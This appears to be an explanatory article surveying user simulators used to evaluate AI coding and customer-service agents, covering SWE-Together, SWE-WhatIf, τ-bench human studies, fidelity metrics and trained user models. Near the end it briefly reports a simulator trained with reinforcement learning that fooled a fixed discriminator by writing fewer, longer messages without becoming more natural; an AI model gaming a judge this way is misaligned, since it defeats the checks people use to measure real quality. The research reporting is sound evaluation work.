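The simulated users in these coding tests pursue goals from a benchmark. Even the terse developer that Raghavendra and colleagues modelled on real sessions works through a benchmark's list of requirements. Tasks can also come from recorded sessions, which contain what a particular developer asked for and what they objected to.

As with any recorded conversation, a tester can't simply send the user's old messages to a new agent. For example, if the user told the original agent to undo a premature commit, that message makes no sense to an agent that hasn't committed anything.

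Earlier tests of question-answering systems had the same problem because they used questions from recorded conversations between people. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, found that 23% of the questions became invalid when a system's own answers replaced the recorded ones. In one conversation, a person asks for a band's first song and then "How did it fare?" If the system can't name a song, "it" refers to nothing. Tests on recorded conversations also ranked two systems in the wrong order. GraphFlow scored higher than BERT on them, but BERT answered slightly more questions correctly in live conversations with people (82.6% against 81.0%).

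A simulator that has only a description of the recorded user can go wrong too. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user labelled "frustrated" because the recorded agent was unhelpful. A simulator given that label may stay frustrated even when the new agent does everything right.

In another of their examples, a recorded agent recommends two products equally often, and customers buy one 80% of the time and the other 20%. A simulator trained on the outcomes of whole conversations reproduces the average of 50%. If a new agent always recommends the better product, it should sell to 80% of customers, but the simulator still predicts 50%. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing users by traits they had before the conversation and by rules for how they react. Their proofs concern trained simulators, but the written instructions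 of a prompted simulator can also contain hindsight.

### How SWE-Together rebuilds a session

Meta's SWE-Together, released in June 2026, was built from 11,260 recorded sessions in four public collections. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 of them into tasks by filtering in three stages:

- Fixed rules kept sessions with several user messages, real code changes and a public, fairly mature project. They removed sessions in which the user wrote most of the final change.
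- A language model removed sessions whose main result depended on something outside the code, such as a deployment, private credentials or a live service.
- An agent restored each project to its starting version, found out how to run its tests and wrote the task. It rejected sessions that it couldn't turn into a working task.

The tested agent receives the project and the user's first message. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator reads a summary of what the agent did and decides whether to speak. The simulator's instructions include an analysis of the recording that covers the user's goal, the constraints and what prompted each later message. The simulator can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to look at something external. By default it says nothing, and the program tells the agent to continue. The simulator can't interrupt a turn or edit files,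 though real users do both.

A language model writes one scoring rubric per task before seeing any tested agent's work. The agent earns the weight of each goal it meets, as in SWE-Interact's goal-discovery score, but here the weights add up to 1.

An attempt succeeds if it scores at least 0.85. With three goals weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, an agent that misses only the last goal scores 0.8 and fails. Wu and colleagues chose a rubric because fixed tests can require details that the user never requested or miss requirements from later messages. The judge can still run code to check a goal.

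Of the 93 tasks that have a recorded solution, only 73 (78%) are passed by that solution. About 35% of the goals the recorded solutions miss concern the process, such as diagnosing a bug before editing, which a finished patch can't show. Some recorded solutions are also incomplete or wrong. The 78% is therefore a point of comparison that agents could exceed.

### Intent Coverage and User Correction

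Two further measures describe the conversation. Intent Coverage checks whether the simulator stayed faithful to the recorded user:

Intent Coverage = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision

Recall measures how much of what the real user asked for appears in the simulator's messages. Precision measures how much of what those messages ask for is something the real user wanted. Intent Coverage was between 0.70 and 0.72 for six of the seven models that Wu and colleagues tested, and 0.68 for GPT-5.5. The simulated users were therefore similarly faithful to the real users across models, which makes the models' scores comparable.

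The level of fidelity is harder to judge. Recall was between 0.71 and 0.74, so the simulator left out some of what the real users had asked for. Leaving out a request is an error if the agent still needed it, but not if the agent had already done the work unprompted, and recall doesn't distinguish the two cases. The precision of 0.65 to 0.72 is more worrying, because a good deal of the simulator's guidance went beyond what the recorded users had requested.

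User Correction estimates how much steering the agent needed:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

In a correction, the user says that the work is wrong or incomplete, while in a nudge the user only expresses doubt. One correction ("the export still fails") and two nudges ("are you sure this handles empty files?", sent twice) add 1.4 in total. New requests, neutral checks and answers to the agent's questions add nothing.

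The table shows the average results of two runs per task.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Solved in both runs (%) | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 52 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 48 | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 46 | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55 | 42 | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52 | 35 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 29 | 1.76 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 26 | 2.17 |

Success and User Correction correlate at −0.92, and Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less steering. The correlation depends mostly on the best model and the two weakest. The four models in between solved 52% to 58% of the tasks and barely differ in User Correction. Without MiniMax, the correlation weakens to −0.81.

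Some of the link between User Correction and the final score also comes from the test's design. The simulator corrects an agent when its work falls short of what the recorded user wanted, and the rubric grades the final code against goals from the same recording, so an agent that keeps missing requirements will do badly on both. User Correction is more informative when two agents finish with the same score, because it shows which one needed more correction.

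### What the other 99% of sessions contained

SWE-Together keeps 0.97% of the sessions it started with, and its filters favour those in which the agent made a substantial change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later release of the collection that supplied 48 of SWE-Together's 109 tasks. In that release, the most common specific request is to explain existing code, and in 25% of sessions the user wrote all the code that was eventually committed. SWE-Together excludes both kinds of session unless the agent also made a substantial change.

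The recorded sessions were a selective sample even before any filtering. Developers in SWE-chat had opted in to publishing their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from one project. If a user gave up and discarded the agent's work, the session usually didn't enter the collection. The simulated users in SWE-Together therefore mostly represent people who kept going until they had something to commit.

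A few projects also supply many of the tasks. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) lists the 65 SWE-Together tasks it reused, and 38 of their names begin with "cli-task" or "pi-mono", which suggests that those 38 come from two projects. An agent that suits those two codebases would have an advantage on much of the test.

None of this makes the comparison between agents unfair, since they all get the same tasks. But Claude Opus 4.8's 63% isn't an estimate of how often it would satisfy developers in general. The figure could be too high or too low for that purpose, because leaving out deployments and live services may make the test easier, while leaving out requests for explanations may make it harder.

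### Intents, criteria and conditions

SWE-Together's simulator can choose when to speak, but the recorded messages largely determine what it can say and in what order. SWE-WhatIf, released in November 2026, tries to capture why the user sent those messages. For each recording, language-model agents draft, review and revise a list of intents, which are outcomes or pieces of information that the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions for raising or dropping it.

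In one recording, a developer wants to change a command-line tool so that its `explain` command prints a help text when the user forgets a flag, an option that specifies what to explain. The model of this developer contains four intents:

| Intent | Criteria | When the user raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Print the help text | It appears when the flag is missing; the command otherwise works as before | In the opening request |
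| Use a new branch | The branch holds the changes; nothing is committed elsewhere | At any time |
| Review the changes | The agent approves them or asks for changes | Once the help text works |
| Add a hint explaining why the help text appears | The hint comes before the help text; the change stays small | If a review suggests it |

After each agent turn, the simulator goes through three steps:

1. Assess: a language model judges which criteria and conditions the agent's work now meets.
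2. Update: fixed rules change the state of each intent. An intent becomes available when its conditions are met, for example, and the simulated user gives up on it if no criterion changes for four turns.
3. Respond: a language model chooses which intents to mention and writes the message in the recorded user's style.

In one replay, the new agent's first version also printed the help text when the flag was present. The assessment showed that the command no longer worked as before, so the simulated user asked the agent to fix it. After the fix, the review became available, and the simulated user sent the project's review command. The agent couldn't run the command, a problem that hadn't occurred in the recording, so the simulated user told it to review the code itself. The review didn't suggest a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the review did suggest a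 hint, and the simulated user then asked for it.

These conditions are close to the reaction rules that Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend, but the simulated user can still have some hindsight. If the recorded user refined a request during the session, the criteria describe the final version, so the simulated user may know from the start what the real one worked out only after seeing a few attempts. Users who change direction are also rare in the model, as only 6 of the 491 intents have a condition for dropping them.

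The simulated user also ignores anything that the recorded user never reacted to, so the evaluation doesn't penalize an agent for annoying its user in new ways. For example, if a new agent fills the code with comments and the recorded user never gave an opinion about comments, the simulated user won't object.

### A score that counts the user's messages

Kim and colleagues combine success and user burden in one number:

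burden-adjusted success = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Here, s is the share of the task's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the recorded user and the simulated user sent after the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals, the recorded user sent five further messages and the simulated user sent eight. The score is 0.8 × 6/9, or 0.53. With five simulated messages it would be 0.8, and with two it would be 1.6. Because the score can exceed 1, it is not a percentage.

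The formula rewards guessing over asking. Suppose a request doesn't specify a date format, the recorded user sent five messages, and an agent that guesses the right format needs three user messages to meet every goal. That agent scores 6/4, or 1.5. If it asks about the format instead, the user's answer is a fourth message and the score drops to 6/5, or 1.2. A wrong guess that the user corrects in one message also scores 1.2, so guessing never scores lower than asking if one message is enough to correct a mistake. If the correction takes two messages, guessing still scores higher on average when the agent has more than a 40% chance of being right.

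A real user might prefer a question about dates to a wrong guess, because answering takes a few seconds, while finding the wrong format may require reading the code or running the program, and the user may not notice it at all. User Correction instead encourages asking, because a wrong guess that the user corrects adds 1 and an answer adds nothing. An agent could then ask dozens of trivial questions without penalty. UserSWE compromises by counting a turn without code changes as half a turn.

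The incentive matters because agents already ask users few questions. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Training agents to maximise burden-adjusted success would probably make them ask even less often.

### Testing the simulator

Kim and colleagues compared four simulators on 89 recorded sessions, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. Besides their own and SWE-Together's, they tested a version of SWE-Interact's terse developer and a plain simulator that had only the list of intents and criteria. There were three tests:

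- Replication: the simulator writes the user's next message, or next three, at points in the recorded session. A language model rates how similar they are to the real ones in content and style.
- Robustness: the same test on sessions with paraphrased messages and some messages merged.
- Adaptation: the simulator talks to two versions of the same agent. One has instructions to repeat actions that the recorded user objected to, such as committing every staged change without asking, and the other has instructions to avoid them.

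If the simulator is faithful, the careful agent should win more often in the adaptation test, because its user has less to complain about. The test checks whether the simulator still behaves plausibly with a system unlike the one in its data. *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, calls this kind of check counterfactual validation.

The first two columns of numbers are similarity scores out of 100. The third shows how often the careful agent had the higher burden-adjusted success, counting ties as half a win. The last shows the share of replays with at least one passive reply. A passive reply is one where the simulated user let the agent carry on when the real user had stepped in, or kept the session going after the real user had stopped.

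| Simulator | Replication | Robustness | Careful agent wins (%) | Replays with a passive reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intents and criteria only | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6 | 3.4 |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6 | 96.1 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3 | 5.6 |

SWE-WhatIf and SWE-Together perform similarly on the first two tests and differ mainly in adaptation. With SWE-WhatIf, the careful agent won on 52 tasks and lost on 23, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the other three simulators, the results are compatible with a 50% win rate. But Kim and colleagues tested each simulator against 50% and didn't test whether SWE-WhatIf's 66.3% is significantly higher than SWE-Together's 55.6%. Even a perfect simulator might not reach 100%, since a careful agent can still write faulty code.

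A script adapts badly to a new agent. When the agent took a different path, SWE-Together's simulator usually had no recorded message that fitted, so it replied passively, accepting the work or telling the agent to continue. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because every simulator had to reply after each turn, whereas SWE-Together normally lets its simulator stay silent. Those extra replies would also count as user burden. In a quarter of the tasks, the careful agent met more of the goals with SWE-Together's simulator but received more messages.

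SWE-WhatIf's simulator makes other mistakes. In 52% of its replays, it asked for work the real user never requested, such as another run of the tests, and in 33% it asked for something too early. A language model labeled these mistakes, and its agreement with one of the researchers was fairly good (Cohen's kappa of 0.65).

The two studies also differ on how human SWE-Together's simulator seems. Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of real and simulated sessions, and the four mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the later study, a language-model judge could separate SWE-Together's replays from the recordings almost perfectly. It was less accurate with SWE-WhatIf's replays, but still better than chance. The studies used different replays and judges, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest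 that a model can detect a simulator that fools a few people.

### Five models on the same sessions

Kim and colleagues then replayed 58 of the SWE-Together tasks once with each of five newer models. The last column gives the models' order in Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions.

| Model | Goals met (%) | Simulated user's messages | Burden-adjusted success (× 100) | Agent Arena |
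|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3 | 6.4 | 81.6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1 | 6.7 | 78.0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 6.3 | 77.2 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9 | 6.2 | 71.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 7.1 | 66.2 | 4 |

SWE-WhatIf's ranking of the five models is closer to Agent Arena's than SWE-Together's leaderboard is, with a Kendall's tau of 0.80 against 0.60 (1 means the same order). This is a difference of only one pair of models, since SWE-WhatIf orders nine of the ten pairs as Agent Arena does and SWE-Together orders eight.

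The best model also depended on the kind of session. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on something that happened during the session, and fourth on the 23 tasks where at least one did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked fourth on the first group and first on the second. Kim and colleagues suggest that the Claude models cope better when new requests come up during the work.

The scores are less convincing than the change in order. On the 35 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each met 71.9% of the goals and averaged almost the same number of messages (5.6 and 5.5), but their burden-adjusted scores were 79.4 and 86.3. The formula divides by the number of messages in each replay, so a few very short replays can raise a model's average a lot. On the 23 tasks, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3 scored within a point of each other, and with one run per task their order could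 easily change.

### Developers replaying their own sessions

In a final study, 16 people who use coding agents each supplied one of their recorded sessions. They first predicted how three named agents would rank on it. They then read replays of up to three turns per agent, without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten chose a different favourite.

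These numbers are less impressive than they sound. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if the second ranking were unrelated to the first, about 13 of the 16 participants would still have changed their ranking and about 11 would have had a new favourite. The participants' expectations were evidently a poor guide to which replay they would prefer. But the study can't show whether the replays revealed lasting differences between the agents or whether another three turns would have changed the order again. Replaying the same session several times with each agent would help to settle that.

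The most common lesson, reported by 12 participants, was that a smaller and cheaper model was good enough for their session. But the agents ran for only three turns, in partly reconstructed projects without network access or installed dependencies, so stronger models may have had little chance to show an advantage.

Participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five participants found their simulated selves too formal or wordy. Three said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have dropped. In one case, the simulated user kept asking for a live test after the agent explained that it had no network access.

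## How closely simulated users match people

Those developers could say whether a simulated message sounded like them, but not whether the agent would have succeeded as often with them as with the simulator. The simulation gap is the difference between simulated users and people in how they behave, how often an agent succeeds with them and how they rate it. Two studies in early 2026 measured the gap by hiring people to play the customers in τ-bench, the customer-service test that scores a conversation mainly by the final state of the database.

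### The same tasks with people and with simulators

For the larger study, reported in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States. Each participant read a customer's instruction, chatted with the agent as that customer and ended the conversation when they thought it was over. They then filled in a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it seemed, and whether they would use it again.

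Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 shop and airline tasks, so each task has three human conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. A GPT-5 judge removed human conversations where the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations and agreed with 34 of the 36 that the judge had accepted.

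Comparing three groups of people also shows how much people differ from each other. A simulator is unlikely to match one group more closely than another group of people does.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons in a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

- Communication style: for example, how long the customer's messages are and how many are polite.
- Information pattern: how much the customer reveals, and how early.
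- Clarification: how often the customer sounds unsure or certain, and what kinds of questions they ask.
- Error reaction: how often the customer shows frustration, accuses the agent or changes plan.
- Outcome calibration: whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people.
- Evaluation: whether the model behind the simulator fills in the survey as the participants did.

Each of the first four components averages several measures. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H is the value for people, the score for that measure is

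100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

Outcome calibration uses an error that Zhou and colleagues adapted from the second study. They sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, ignore its sign, and average the differences according to the number of tasks:

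calibration error = Σ (tasks at the level / all tasks) × |success with simulator − success with people|

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent solves 90% of the easy tasks with the simulator and 80% with people. On the hard tasks, it solves 30% with the simulator and 50% with people. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.15. The average success rates differ by only five points because the simulator's overestimate on easy tasks partly cancels out its underestimate on hard ones, but the calibration error counts both.

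The index is the mean of the four behaviour scores, the evaluation score and 100 × (1 − calibration error). These are the results for four of the simulators:

| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Evaluation | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
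| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0, well below the 92.7 that people scored. More capable models were not generally better at playing the customer. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku.

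The index is a poor guide to which simulator gives an accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounded much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, yet its calibration error was less than half as large and no larger than the error between groups of people. Calibration error is therefore the better measure for someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds. The index is more useful for judging overall resemblance, since four of its six parts describe how the customer writes and behaves.

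### How simulated customers behave

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number, the human participant playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account, so the participant then gave a user ID. When the agent asked which order it was, the participant wasn't sure. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the first request in full sentences, giving the name and ZIP code and saying it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately. GPT-4o needed three turns, while the participant needed eight.

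People also objected to mistakes more bluntly than simulated users did. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help identifying the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the other one. An agent that gets this kind of help doesn't have to recover from its mistake.

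Simulators can also exaggerate human traits. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. When the agent couldn't find one simulated customer's account, the customer wondered whether it was "cursed with bad luck today". The human participant with the same task gave a name and ZIP code and asked whether not having the order number was a problem.

Zhou and colleagues measured these differences mostly by matching words and phrases, so the figures are approximate. The error-reaction score counts signs of frustration in all the customer's messages, not just those that follow a mistake by the agent.

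### Success rates and customer ratings

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The highest of so many results is partly luck, but a gap of 14 points is too large for chance alone. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" because the simulated users supply information early and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes.

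By contrast, the agent did worse with the four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following a complicated role. An agent's low success rate with a simulator therefore doesn't indicate that the simulator is realistic.

The participants often disagreed with the benchmark's scoring of which conversations had succeeded. They rated 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 as unsuccessful or only partly successful. In some of the second group, the agent may have been right to refuse, since the reward was 1 in 81% of the cases where participants said that company policy had prevented what they wanted.

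The 70.6% includes both conversations that failed unfairly and conversations where the agent made a mistake that the participant didn't notice, and the study doesn't separate them. Errors in the older τ-bench tasks can make a good conversation fail. But participants could also miss real mistakes, because they couldn't inspect the final database and were only playing customers, so they never received the wrong parcel.

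Language models also gave more generous survey ratings than people did. On the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded the participants' by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% of the scale for its overall performance. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Different countries and dialects

*Lost in Simulation* uses fewer tasks but covers a wider range of people. The researchers chose 18 shop tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The nine groups of participants differed by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect. Most groups had about 40 people. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that these wouldn't influence how people played the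 role.

Before comparing simulators with people, the study compared them with each other on all 115 shop tasks. GPT-4o solved 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three runs with the same Claude customer typically varied by about three points, so the smaller differences could be noise. The nine-point difference between the two Claude customers probably isn't noise, and it is large enough to reverse the ranking of two agents tested with different simulators. It may be partly due to contamination, because Sonnet 4.5 is new enough to have seen the tasks in training.

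On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

The agent also succeeded more often with White participants who mainly spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black participants who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%). After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the first group. With the second group, the agent more often chose the right action but got its details wrong (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2%).

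Among participants over 55, the gap was 19 points, but the smaller group had only 22 people. Because the two groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show which features of the conversations caused the gap. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

The simulator represented the first group better, with a calibration error of 11.7 points against 20.3 for the second. Testing an agent for the public with a single simulated customer gives one average success rate, which can't show whether the agent serves some customers worse than others.

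### Comparing the two studies

| | Zhou and colleagues | *Lost in Simulation* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people in the United States | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Source of the difficulty levels | Average over all the simulators | Five runs per task with one simulator |

The first study found that simulators inflate success, while the second found that they underestimate it on the hardest tasks. On average, though, both found higher success with simulators than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, the success rate with the simulator was 50.0%, about five points higher than with people in the United States but almost the same as with speakers of Standard American English.

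Regression to the mean probably explains part of the underestimate. The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then chose three tasks with no successes, three with one success, and so on up to five. A task that succeeds 30% of the time in simulation has a 17% chance of failing all five runs. In five more runs with the same simulator, it would probably succeed once or twice. People would therefore seem to do better than the simulator on such a task even if they behaved exactly like it.

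As a rough estimate, if all true success rates between 0% and 100% were equally common, tasks that failed five times in a row would still succeed about 14% (1/7) of the time, nearly half of the 30.8% observed with people. Under the same assumption, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 9 points, compared with the 15.1 points the study measured.

Regression to the mean explains little of the overestimate on the tasks with three successes in five runs. Their true success rate would be about 57% under this assumption, still far above the 39.0% with people. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could change the result. Running the original simulator again on the same 18 tasks would show how much of each gap remains.

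The researchers reran the tasks with a simulator told to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They conclude that difficulty depends on the simulator's prompt. However, a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about three times in four even with the same prompt, because each task is run only five times. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem by averaging over many simulators.

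Both studies have another weakness that could make simulators look too easy. A person playing a role can misread the instructions and ask for the wrong bottle, which a real customer is less likely to do. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some of the participants' mistakes were misunderstandings that real customers would also have. Others may have happened only because the participants were following someone else's instructions. If so, the agent would do better with real customers than either study suggests.

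### Personas and user profiles

Zhou and colleagues tested whether telling a simulator what it does wrong makes it behave more like people. On 50 tasks, they prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

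The fall in the index overstates the change in behaviour because the formula is sensitive to rare events. The share of messages with emotional words fell from 1.3%, the same as for people, to 0.7%, and that small change cut the emotion score from 100 to 70. The rise in the calibration error is more worrying, although 50 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. Zhou and colleagues treat the experiment as a warning that fixing one behaviour can disturb another, but they don't conclude that prompting can't work.

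*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started from the behaviour of real users instead. Of 16,000 sessions with AI agents, 75.9% had more than one user message, and users corrected the agent in 38.7% of those. The researchers wrote rules for simulated users based on this behaviour, such as keeping messages short, asking one question at a time and checking the agent's calculations. They also gave each simulated user an occupation, a level of technical skill and a set of facts to remember. Training on the resulting conversations improved two models' scores on a new benchmark, but that benchmark also uses a simulated user. The improvement therefore doesn't show that agents succeed as often with these simulated users as with people.

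In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users with people more directly. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models, either on a maths problem or on a document such as an email or blog post. The participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same people in new conversations with the same assistants, and another copy of GPT-4o rated those conversations.

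Without a profile, the simulated maths student wrote 90 words per message, while real students wrote 16. A profile describing how the person interacted, including their typical message length, reduced the simulated student's messages to 24 words. It also raised the correlation between ratings from simulated and human conversations from 0.61 to 0.77. A correlation of 1 means that both put the assistants in the same order. For documents, a fuller profile raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. Each correlation covers 27 combinations of an assistant with a level of difficulty or type of document.

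The remaining disagreement comes partly from using GPT-4o as the rater. When it rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with the participants' own at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. Using a simulated user as well lowered the correlation further, but not by much for maths.

These figures probably overstate how closely the simulators would match people in new tests. The researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator was supposed to reproduce. The profile for a document, for example, lists preferences the person may have formed while reading the assistant's drafts. The researchers also used the same data to choose the best of ten simulator designs and to calculate the reported correlations. A stricter test would use profiles from one set of conversations to predict the ratings in another.

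Even so, Dou and colleagues tested whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, which the two τ-bench studies couldn't do because they used only one agent with people. A simulator that adds ten points to every agent's score still ranks them correctly, but it may not if it adds 15 points to one agent and 5 to another. The results for maths and writing suggest that a simulator with profiles can rank assistants reasonably well when they differ a lot, as the small Phi-3 models and GPT-4o did. The results are weaker evidence for agents with similar abilities.

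### Models trained on real users' messages

Most simulators use a model trained to be a helpful assistant, which may be why they are so polite and thorough. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead used about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a small model, UserLM-8B, to predict the user's messages and when the user would stop. The model received only a summary of what the user wanted, so it had to learn how people word their requests.

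When playing a user, UserLM-8B writes messages that are far more human in style than GPT-4o's. A program that detects AI-written text gave them an average score of 80 for human authorship, compared with 90 for real users' messages and 3 for GPT-4o's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with divided instructions on 65 maths and Python tasks, GPT-4o solved 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o playing the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8B in that role.

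Naous and colleagues call the lower figure, 57.4%, more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks, so nothing shows that it is closer to the score the assistant would get with real users. Some of the drop may not reflect the assistant's ability. UserLM-8B passed on about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o. It also added demands far more often, such as a new name for a function or a ban on certain commands. An assistant that followed such a demand could fail the original tests.

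In a comparison with people on τ-bench, UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A complicated shop or airline task requires the customer to remember exact conditions, which training on the style of ordinary chats doesn't teach.

Its successor, UserLM-2.0, addresses this weakness. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, first trained a model on real users' messages and then improved it with reinforcement learning. For each simulated conversation, it received the reward

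quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the messages convey. Naturalness is 1 if a second model, the discriminator, classifies the messages as written by a person, and 0 otherwise. Termination gives a small bonus for stopping once the user has stated everything and a penalty for stopping too soon.

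The discriminator needed retraining every 25 steps. When it was kept fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing fewer, longer messages, without becoming more natural.

In the final test, a conversation was valid if it passed the quality check, conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. Of UserLM-2.0's conversations, 46.2% were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations.

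This is clear progress on staying on task, but the evidence on naturalness is mixed. The strictest of the three detectors, which was trained specifically to recognise the simulator under test, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning. Real conversations averaged 96.4%. UserLM-2.0 also did poorly on complicated requests. Only 12.6% of its conversations with seven requirements were valid, compared with 82% of real ones.

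Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 only on chatbot conversations, always with the same small assistant. They didn't check whether an assistant succeeds as often with UserLM-2.0 as with people, and the users it simulates have no files to inspect or orders to change.

*MIMESIS* (2026) does compare success rates, and on τ-bench its trained simulator had a calibration error of 0.069, against 0.188 for GPT-5.5. The 0.069 is slightly below the 0.081 that Zhou and colleagues found between groups of people, so a trained simulator can apparently reproduce success rates on these tasks about as well as another group of people. The error depends on the agent and on how the researchers group the tasks, so small differences between separate papers mean little.

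### Calibrated user embeddings

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes a method that learns how to instruct an existing model instead of training a new simulator. A trained program turns a user's behaviour in a conversation into an embedding, and a second program translates the embedding into written instructions about behaviour and style that any language model can follow. To create training data, a model compared each real user's messages with what four simulators would have written at the same point and with messages from other people. The simulator also receives eight examples from similar users.

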